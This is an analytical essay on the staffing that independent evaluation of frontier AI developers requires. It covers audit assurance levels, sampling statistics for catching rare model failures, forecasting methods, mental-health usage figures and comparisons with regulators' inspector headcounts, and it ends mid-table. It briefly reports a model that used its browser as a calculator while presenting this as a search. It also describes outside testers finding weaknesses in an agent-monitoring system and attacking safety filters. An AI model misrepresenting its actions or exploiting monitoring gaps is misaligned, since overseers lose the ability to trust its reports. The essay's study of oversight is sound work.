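# How Many People It Takes to Evaluate a Frontier AI Developer

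## What an outside evaluator is asked to check

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Independent evaluators are government institutes, non-profits or firms outside those companies that test their models or examine their practices and form their own conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, much the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The public is far larger, and OpenAI claimed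 more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*.

People disagree about whether such a small team can usefully check such a large company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a round-up of comments from security vendors, most of them more favourable than his. Anthropic has named four conditions for an outside evaluator. It must have the expertise to analyse a model's capabilities and notice when a test has failed, be financially and operationally independent of the developer, have access that extends to how the developer trained and safeguarded its models, and be free to publish without prior restriction.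 None of these conditions sets a minimum headcount. The number of people needed depends first on the task, and "checking a developer" covers at least four different tasks.

### Four things to check

One job is to find out what a model can do. Developers use evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to decide whether a new model has reached a threshold at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of the threshold for doing AI research on its own, an outside evaluator can rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring to see whether the result holds. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives this example and adds that such reruns often reveal subtle problems in the original testing. The work needs engineers who understand statistics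 and a specialist for each danger, such as a biologist for biological weapons. The specialist also has to judge whether the test measures the danger at all, since a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles more than the ability to break into a real network.

Safeguards stop a model from doing harm it is capable of: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people and software agents use it. To check a filter that should block help with cyberattacks, a tester tries to get past it as an attacker would, then looks at what the model produces with the filter switched off. The people who do this well resemble penetration testers, the security professionals companies hire to break into their own systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal, points out that results vary with the tester's skill. A failure to break a filter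 is therefore weak evidence that the filter works unless the tester is good.

In an audit, an evaluator checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, which may be the company's own policy, a law or accepted industry practice. If a developer promises not to sell a model until it has passed certain tests, an auditor can pick one release, compare the date of the test results with the date of the sign-off, read the record of any objections and ask the staff involved what happened. This work requires people who can read records and conduct interviews, and who know the technology well enough to notice when an answer doesn't make sense.

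Audits may include evaluations, and sometimes the auditor's main task is to judge whether an argument is sound. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic relied on. Later that year, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' findings about the speed of research at Anthropic with the company's safety policy. She judged that Anthropic had already crossed one of the policy's thresholds, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi.

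The remaining job is to find out what happens when the public uses the product. An evaluator might sample conversations in which users appear to be in mental distress and estimate how often the model's replies made things worse. This work needs clinicians and survey statisticians more than hackers. Evaluators can't settle the question with tests on their own computers, because the answer depends on who the users are and what they ask, and the developer holds those records. Developers guard them closely, for good privacy reasons. Infobae notes that customer data is among the information Anthropic's staff may not share with the METR team, so even an evaluator working inside the company may have little evidence to use.

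Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that outside assessments mostly covered what models can do and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception. Few covered how companies govern risk or the controls around the model.

### How wide an audit should be

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a good deal more. They propose four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to carry out cyberattacks;
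- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files;
- information security, including theft of user data or of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model;
- "emergent social phenomena", by which they mean harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

The list was tested against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. Its categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that did no very significant harm. By design, the list excludes slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills as people hand analytical work to machines.

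A single category can call for all four jobs. For misuse, evaluators have to measure how much a model helps an attacker, attack the filters, check whether the company bans the accounts it says it bans, and find out how much abuse still gets through.

The proposal also calls for auditing the whole company rather than any one model. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, variants for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled can still misjudge the company if a version that nobody examined is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give other examples. The developer may change a filter setting after the audit, so that the same model behaves differently, or the public service may be secure while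 the machines that store the weights are not. Auditors should therefore also examine the computing hardware, how the company divides it between projects, and who makes which decisions.

The reasoning seems sound, though some of the authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR. They also say that frontier AI auditing in this full sense did not yet exist when they wrote.

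### Access and units of work

How much of this an evaluator can do depends on what the developer lets it see. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only what goes into a model and what comes out, much as a customer does. White-box access adds the model's internal computations or weights. With grey-box access, which lies between the two, the evaluator might see the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or the raw scores it uses to pick each next word, but not the weights. The boundaries are not sharp. Brundage and colleagues give those two items as examples of grey-box access in their glossary, but also list them alongside black-box access in the package for their lowest level of audit. They report that most evaluators had only black-box access.

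Access to a model is different from access to a company. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and internal tools, but Anthropic withholds details of how it designs its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines full white-box access strictly, to include a model's architecture and training data, so the researchers do not have it. An evaluator could also receive a model's weights without ever speaking to an employee.

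Engagements last from a few weeks to several years, so comparing them requires a common unit, such as the person-week, which is one person working for one week. In October 2026 METR's *Updates* listed an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, a total of six person-weeks. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time for a year. Six people embedded full time for a year would be six FTE, or roughly 300 person-weeks before holidays, about fifty times the effort of the OpenAI exercise.

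### Finding a fault, confirming a claim, giving assurance

An evaluator may report a fault, confirm one of the developer's claims, or give assurance that no serious fault exists. Six person-weeks can be more than enough time to reach one of these conclusions but far too little for another.

One good example is enough to show a fault. The two people at OpenAI discovered several new weaknesses in the monitoring system, and that finding is valid even if they left other parts unexamined. Luck and skill matter more than the number of testers, though more testers will usually find more faults.

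To confirm a claim, an evaluator has to examine the subject of the claim. A few people can check a narrow claim, such as "we ran this test and the model scored below the threshold". Broader claims need more evidence, and much of it belongs to the company. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions, interviews with key employees and its own earlier tests. Such a confirmation is useful, but it depends partly on what the company chooses to hand over. The evaluator may also decline to confirm a claim, as METR did in the May 2026 review.

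Assurance that no serious fault exists extends to what the evaluator did not examine. It therefore depends on coverage, the share of the relevant models, risks, records or uses that the evaluator has examined. Suppose a developer has forty versions of its models in use, one of which lacks a vital safeguard. A team that examines four of them, chosen at random, has a one in ten chance of including the faulty one, and will otherwise get four clean results while the fault remains.

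Clean results on forty versions would still leave room for doubt. The test may have been too weak to expose a problem, the developer may have changed a version since it was tested, or there may be a forty-first version that nobody mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this last difficulty the completeness problem, and it gets much worse if the company may be trying to deceive the evaluator. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how many of these doubts they remove.

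| Level | Typical length | Who does the work | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Accredited evaluators, with outside specialists where necessary | Faults in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
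| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, with specialist teams | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Lead auditors and many subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion unknown to the people who designed the checks |

In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 within months. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That wording is accurate, but a hurried reader will take it to mean that the system can't do so. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor has agreed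 to do something more modest.

Krell's objection is strongest against claims of overall assurance. He told Global Security Mag that in audits of large computer systems he has seen two auditors report real findings from the areas they had time to reach, but he dismissed what such audits imply about the rest as "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Krell therefore accepts that two auditors can find faults. A check is meaningful if the evaluator's work can support the particular result they claim, so six people may do meaningful work at Anthropic without being able to vouch for the company.

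*Frontier AI Auditing* describes who should carry out each level of audit but not how many auditors each level requires. In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues write that whether there are enough auditors depends on factors such as the number of clients and audits, the breadth and depth of each audit, and how many qualified people can be found. Their examples do not include the number of people who use a developer's products.

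## Sampling theory: does the work grow with the number of users?

Brundage and colleagues had good reason to leave the number of users out of their examples. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model misbehaves can read a random sample of conversations. The sample size depends on how rare the misbehaviour is and how precise the answer has to be, and hardly at all on whether it is drawn from a million conversations or a billion. For the same reason, opinion pollsters question about as many people in a small country as in a large one.

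### How many conversations to read

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in a fraction p of its conversations, and an evaluator reads n conversations picked at random. Any one of them is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator wants that probability to be no more than 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

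n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this rule for zero findings in 1983, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's research lab that applies the rule to AI models.

For a behaviour that turns up once in 1,000 conversations, the evaluator needs to read about 3,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person. For a behaviour that turns up once in a million, the evaluator needs to read about 3 million conversations, which takes 100,000 hours, or about 60 person-years at 1,650 working hours a year.

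The number of conversations a reader must sample depends only slightly on the total. If a service has 100,000 conversations and 100 of them are harmful, a reader must sample about 2,950 for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. If the service is twelve thousand times as large, with 1.2 billion conversations and the same rate of harm, the reader must sample 2,995, which takes an extra hour and a half.

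An evaluator can also use the rule to interpret a clean result. After 3,000 harmless conversations, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful conversations is below 1 in 1,000, but it may still be 1 in 1,500. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) deals with models after extra training intended to make failures rarer. Two thousand outputs per model typically contained no failures, but "zero is not a rate", and the clean results couldn't show whether the extra training had helped.

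Measuring a rate takes far more reading than catching one example. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of conversations read. A margin of one tenth of p requires about 384/p conversations. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 384,000 conversations, or nearly eight years' work for one person. A margin of half the rate requires only about 15,000 conversations, which take about 500 hours to read.

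Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the last, but small tests provide little evidence for this when the harm is rare. In Kaur's example, a developer says it has halved a harm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. An evaluator runs AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, and gets no harmful reply. This result is 0.77 times as likely at the old rate as at the new one, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. By Kaur's formula, the evaluator would need about 4,600 prompts for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold. If the developer claims to have halved a rate of 1 in 100, the evaluator needs only 458, fewer than AdvBench contains. Kaur checked eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

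### What more users change

A rare fault occurs more often when a service has more users. If each of OpenAI's weekly users started just one conversation, the service would have roughly 1.2 billion conversations a week, and a one-in-a-million fault would occur about 1,200 times. On a service with 1.2 million conversations a week, it would occur about once. An evaluator would need the same 3 million conversations on either service to be fairly sure of seeing it.

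| Frequency of the fault | Conversations needed | Reading time for people | Cases a week in 1.2 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours | 12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 120,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100,000 hours (60 person-years) | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 million hours (600 person-years) | 120 |

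An evaluator of a small service might reasonably stop at the second or third row, but at OpenAI's size even the event in the last row happens to 120 people every week.

The work does grow with the number of users if the standard limits the number of cases instead of the rate. Suppose an authority will accept at most 12 cases of some harm a week. For a service with 1.2 million weekly conversations, that limit is a rate of 1 in 100,000, which an evaluator can check by reading about 300,000 conversations. For a service with a thousand times as many users and 1.2 billion weekly conversations, it is 1 in 100 million, and the evaluator has to read about 300 million.

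The right standard depends on the harm. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash runs the same risk however many others are asking, so the rate of harm is the natural measure. If the worry is that the model will help somebody build a weapon, one success may be too many, so the total number of cases matters. Reading conversations at random is a poor way to find such cases, and evaluators do better to attack the model deliberately.

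### Letting a model read first

No evaluator of METR's size can spend 60 person-years on one question, so a model has to do most of the reading. The model reads all 3 million conversations and flags the suspicious ones, and people read only those. Suppose it flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will then produce about 3,000 false flags along with roughly 3 real cases. People can read those in about 100 hours, a thousandth of the time needed to read every conversation.

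Someone has to read the flagged conversations. Reporting only the share flagged would put the fault at 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in a million. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a similar point in a footnote, comparing the detection of distressed users to a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company that wants to catch a useful share of distressed users has to accept similar false positives.

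The saving also depends on how many real cases the automated reader misses. If it catches only half of the real cases, it will find an average of 1.5 in the 3 million conversations, and the chance of finding any falls from 95% to about 78%. The evaluator can make up for this by collecting 6 million conversations, but only if they know the reader misses half.

Counting the cases that the automated reader misses is much harder than counting its false positives. People read every flagged conversation, so they see every false positive. The missed cases are among nearly 3 million conversations that no person reads, at a rate of about 1 in 2 million. By the 3/p rule, a person would have to read 6 million unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. That would take 200,000 hours, twice the work that the automated reader replaced.

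Evaluators can partly solve this problem by planting cases. If they add 300 invented examples to the sample and the automated reader flags every one, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 examples of that kind. But the invented examples may be more obvious than real ones, and evaluators can't plant faults that nobody has thought of. A second automated reader helps a little because it may catch what the first one missed, but two similar models could easily overlook the same things.

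People don't always agree on what counts as a real case, either. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If 3 of 3,000 flags are real cases, a disagreement over one of them changes the estimate by a third.

### Where the calculation fails

The 3/p rule treats each conversation as a separate draw from one fixed population. Real traffic isn't like that.

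Conversations by the same person resemble each other. Suppose 3,000 conversations come from 300 people, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two by the same person. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 545 independent conversations. A clean result then rules out only rates above about 1 in 180. Evaluators can avoid most of the loss by taking one conversation from each of 3,000 people, if the developer's records make that possible.

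Laboratory tests have the same weakness when a model tries one task many times. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that developers have published. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's from a set of tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be treated directly as a number of independent trials. A published 0% with no denominator is even weaker evidence, because the developer may simply have rounded down.

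Users also change what they do after a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, and that the user base is becoming more global. So a rate measured in spring may be wrong by autumn even if the model hasn't changed.

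Attackers are a worse problem because they search for the rare case. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 100 attempts, an attacker who repeats it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same 3/p rule that the evaluator uses. Once the attacker posts a working prompt online, a one-in-a-million fault can quickly become common. *SCARCE* (2026), a proposed method for estimating rare failures, therefore estimates how often the model will break its safety policy given an assumed fraction of hostile users. An outside evaluator will seldom know what fraction to assume.

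Skilled testing can replace a great deal of reading for this kind of fault. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails to break a model, that is as informative as a clean run on roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are illustrative, and real testers would have trouble establishing their own, but the comparison favours a few very good attackers over many readers.

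The strongest reason to expect the work to grow is that a model may behave well in English and badly in Tamil, or well in the chat product and badly inside another company's software. If one language accounts for 1% of conversations and the model mishandles 5% of those, a general sample of 3,000 will include about 30 conversations in that language, and there is a 21% chance that all 30 look fine. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in each of 50 languages across four products, an evaluator needs 200 separate samples of 3,000, or 600,000 conversations. Reading them would take 20,000 hours, or 12 person-years if people do all of it. Ten times as many users of the same product in the same language would add almost no work, but a company tends to add languages and products as it gains users, so user numbers are a rough sign of how much there is to check.

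### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The 3/p rule uses little of the information available from each test, because it records only whether a reply was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to learn more from each prompt in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that draws a refusal on one attempt has some small probability of drawing a harmful answer on another, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. It can be measured even when no harmful answer has appeared, because a model assigns a probability to every word it might write next.

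Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger public will produce more extreme ones. The method estimates how extreme they will get:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small test, say 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are (the top 1 in 100, the top 1 in 1,000).
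4. Fit a straight line through those points and extend it to the top 1 in 100,000, the worst prompt to expect among 100,000.

The straight line has a basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one that produces a straight line.

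They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The average error was still about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

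This is attractive for a small team because it is almost entirely automated. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated across no more than three orders of magnitude, and a test of 1,000 prompts is six orders of magnitude short of a billion conversations. They think the line would extend that far with only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody can check without generating millions or billions of replies. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, so the experiments didn't cover changes in the public or attackers who adapt. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, though many other sentences would have been just as harmful. The version of the method that takes less computation needs the raw scores behind the model's choice of words, which a black-box evaluator doesn't get. With outputs alone, the researchers needed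 at least 100 replies to every prompt.

Other researchers have found ways to make rare failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal computations to create an unsafe version, counts that version's failures, and then corrects for the adjustment. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a harm probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt, whereas the 3/p rule would require 30,000 samples to see one failure. But evaluators can use the method only if they are able to alter the model's internal computations.

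Williams and colleagues tested a more direct method in July 2026. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message, had the next model write the reply, and used another OpenAI model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the resulting forecasts with what happened, using about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by half or more, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts could also make a prediction, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

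The method did less well on exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was on how often the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they hope to fix.

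The study also shows how far a real search falls short of the 3/p rule. With 700,000 conversations, the rule gives a 95% chance of meeting any behaviour more common than about 1 in 230,000. The researchers claimed to detect only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that their automated audit would need to meet a behaviour ten times before noticing it, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. There is little evidence that ten examples are enough. The audit would have caught the calculator trick before release, but that is one fairly common behaviour. The researchers say that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

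Outsiders can use a version of the method without OpenAI's records. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Using 100,000 of its conversations for each model, Williams and colleagues estimated rates that were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time. For misbehaviours that involve deception, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader could not read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. A couple of engineers with enough computing power could run such a check on several developers' models and learn roughly which failures are common, provided the public still talks to chatbots much as it did in 2023.

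### What developers have measured

Once a product is in use, developers can study its conversations, so they don't need forecasts. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
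| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The newsletter Platformer calculated that, among 800 million weekly users, the percentages meant 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added up. The two columns have different denominators and, for suicide, different criteria. OpenAI counted users only if the signs were explicit, but also counted messages with implicit signs.

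To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched its traffic for matches. It warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The announcement omits the sample size, the margin of error, the number of false flags, and the number of cases the search missed. A company with that much traffic can make sampling error negligible, so the detector's errors matter far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 healthy users in every 10,000, those mistakes would account for most of the 7 in 10,000 reported for psychosis and mania.

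OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the percentages. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, puts weekly users above 900 million but gives no new rates. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides*, a later article about lawsuits against the company, still uses the 0.15% from 2025, which at 900 million users comes to 1.35 million people a week. Williams and colleagues give more recent figures for a related measure, how often the model itself replies badly. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7. Those figures exclude business customers, temporary chats and anything with a file attached, and they don't measure how many users were in distress.

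Anthropic studies its users' conversations with Clio, a tool it described in 2024. A model summarises the conversations and sorts the summaries into groups, and staff see descriptions of the groups instead of the chats. Clio drops very small groups to protect privacy, so it is good at showing what people commonly use Claude for but poor at finding a one-in-a-million fault.

An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could check some of its figures quickly. Clinicians could read 400 randomly chosen flags in about 13 hours, at two minutes each, and estimate the share that were genuine to within five percentage points. To confirm the 0.07% figure to within half its value, evaluators would need a random sample of about 22,000 users and about 730 hours, assuming one conversation is enough to judge each person. That assumption may be optimistic, since the signs could be in a conversation outside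 the sample. Evaluators could also plant invented cases to test for misses, though this test has the weaknesses already described. Two or three people could do all of this in a few months.

Without such records, which even METR's team at Anthropic doesn't get, outsiders can't check how common distress is. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) blames much of the public's ignorance on the companies' deliberate opacity. Outsiders might get some answers without seeing private conversations if they designed the sample and the developer's staff ran it.

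Outsiders can still test how the model replies to someone in distress, by posing as that person or having a program do so. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than the older GPT-4o. These results are consistent with OpenAI's claims of progress, but they don't show how often real users get a bad reply.

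A dispute in October 2026 shows what a small test can establish and what it can leave unresolved. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI reported that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, a figure that only the company can calculate. The same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of the teen version using a little over a dozen accounts it had created. It found that parents got no timely alert from any of them when the conversations turned to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If the accounts were typical, the zero-findings rule makes it very unlikely that alerts arrive on time for more than about a fifth of families. OpenAI replied that the accounts weren't typical, because the parental controls can take hours to start working and much of the testing may have finished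 before they did. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Testing a thousand more accounts set up in the same way wouldn't resolve the disagreement, but OpenAI's log of when each account's controls became active probably would.

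## Comparison with other industries: how many inspectors regulators employ

Evaluating a frontier AI developer involves reading its internal records, interviewing its staff and judging its arguments. Regulators of banks, power stations and aircraft makers have done similar work for decades, so their staffing is a rough guide to how many people are needed. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a public body might need hundreds of full-time staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. This appears to be the first published estimate based on the staffing of other regulators.

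### An estimate from nine industries

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. For each, they estimated how many people at the responsible public body collect or judge evidence about companies, and divided that number by the industry's annual revenue in billions of dollars. They multiplied the result by 25 because they put the US generative AI industry's 2024 revenue at $25 billion.

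The table repeats the calculation using the inputs in the researchers' appendix. Developers' revenues have grown several times over since 2024, so the last column gives the result for an illustrative industry revenue of $100 billion. The ninth regime, computer security at defence contractors, is missing because the researchers had no count of the Defense Department staff involved.

| Regime | Audit staff | Revenue used ($ billion) | Staff per $ billion | Staff for AI at $25 billion | Staff for AI at $100 billion |
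|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security at nuclear plants | 36 | 0.36 | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Aviation safety | 1,822 | 63 | 29 | 720 | 2,900 |
| Computer security of the power grid | 11 | 0.81 | 14 | 340 | 1,400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 185 | 6.5 | 160 | 650 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 50 | 14 | 3.6 | 90 | 360 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 33.5 | 0.24 | 6 | 24 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 161 | 0.19 | 5 | 19 |
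| Company accounts | 2 | 145 | 0.01 | Under 1 | 1 |

The published figures are ranges, such as 600 to 900 people for aviation and 100 to 200 for medical devices. For nuclear plants, the paper gives 67 staff per billion, but the correct figure is 100 (36 divided by 0.36). This error makes the published range for nuclear plants, 1,250 to 2,000 people, too low.

Stein and colleagues narrowed this range to "hundreds" by ranking the industries by what they call criticality. An industry is critical if it could do severe or unpredictable harm to outsiders, if its claims are expensive to verify, and if auditors need to see sensitive information. Public bodies tend to do the auditing themselves in critical industries with few firms. In other industries, they mostly set rules and supervise private auditors. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI may belong with nuclear security, aviation and medical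 devices, for which the published figures range from 100 to 2,000.

At $100 billion in revenue, the same three regimes would give between 650 and 10,000 people. That range is too wide to plan with, and revenue growth is a poor reason to hire inspectors. If a developer sells the same model to twice as many people, its revenue may double with little more to check. If a price war then halves its revenue, the formula would cut the number of inspectors by half, though the model would be just as dangerous. Stein and colleagues concede that demand for audits need not track the size of the industry, and they call their figures a first, simplistic estimate.

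Many of the inputs are guesses. The revenue figure for nuclear plants is their spending on computer security, which the researchers derived from a worldwide market figure by assuming that several categories of customer each bought an equal share. If they had used the plants' electricity sales, at say $30 billion a year, the same 36 people would come to 1.2 per billion dollars, and the AI industry of 2024 would have needed 30 inspectors instead of 2,500. The $14 billion figure for European platforms is less than Google alone earns in Europe.

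The staff counts have similar problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 5,140 people in its Flight Standards office, which has three areas of responsibility. Stein and colleagues assumed that a third of them worked on the area that includes inspection, then subtracted a fifth of that third for enforcement, which left 1,370. They added a third of the 1,354 people in aircraft certification because two of that office's six tasks resembled auditing. Many Flight Standards inspectors oversee airlines and pilots, but the calculation only includes revenue from aircraft. For company accounts, Stein and colleagues counted two people, who handle appointments and the budget for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. They left out the board itself, which inspects audit firms and employs hundreds of people.

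The raw headcounts are more informative than the scaled ones. The agencies that examine aircraft and medical devices themselves have well over a thousand people for the job, while those that leave most of the examining to private firms have 30 or fewer. Nuclear computer security is an exception, with 36 people auditing directly. When a public body has a small staff, another organization often has a large one. Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these regimes works well, so a regulator's current staffing doesn't prove that it has enough people.

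The paper also attempts to estimate staffing from the audit tasks themselves. Eleven people with experience of AI auditing filled in a worksheet on the staff needed to audit one new model, both at the time and within one to three years if the risks turned out to be critical. Three came from AI developers, three from regulators, two from universities and three from non-profits. For the critical case, they estimated that running standard automated tests would take one to three people one week, and that collecting evidence on the company's quality management would take one to three people two to eight weeks.

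Four other tasks would each take 10 to 100 people for a month:

- attacks on the model by experts in particular dangers, such as biological weapons;
- attempts to draw out dangerous abilities and tendencies with software tools built around the model;
- experiments on how people behave when they use it, and monitoring of real use;
- studies of its effects on society.

Together these tasks come to between 40 and 400 person-months per model, or about 3 to 33 FTE. The estimate for each task spans a tenfold range, which the respondents attributed to new methods and unfamiliar threats, so even practitioners could say little about how many staff are needed. In the main text, Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, but they don't say for how long. That number is near the bottom of the worksheet's range, though the worksheet's tasks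 may cover several threats at once.

### Inspectors per firm

These totals each cover a country's whole industry. Stein and colleagues assumed six firms when they measured how concentrated the AI market is. Split evenly among six firms, their published range of 100 to 2,000 people would give each firm about 17 to 330 inspectors. Some regulators offer a more direct comparison, because they assign people to a particular bank, plant or manufacturer.

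| Regime | People per firm or site | What they do themselves | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
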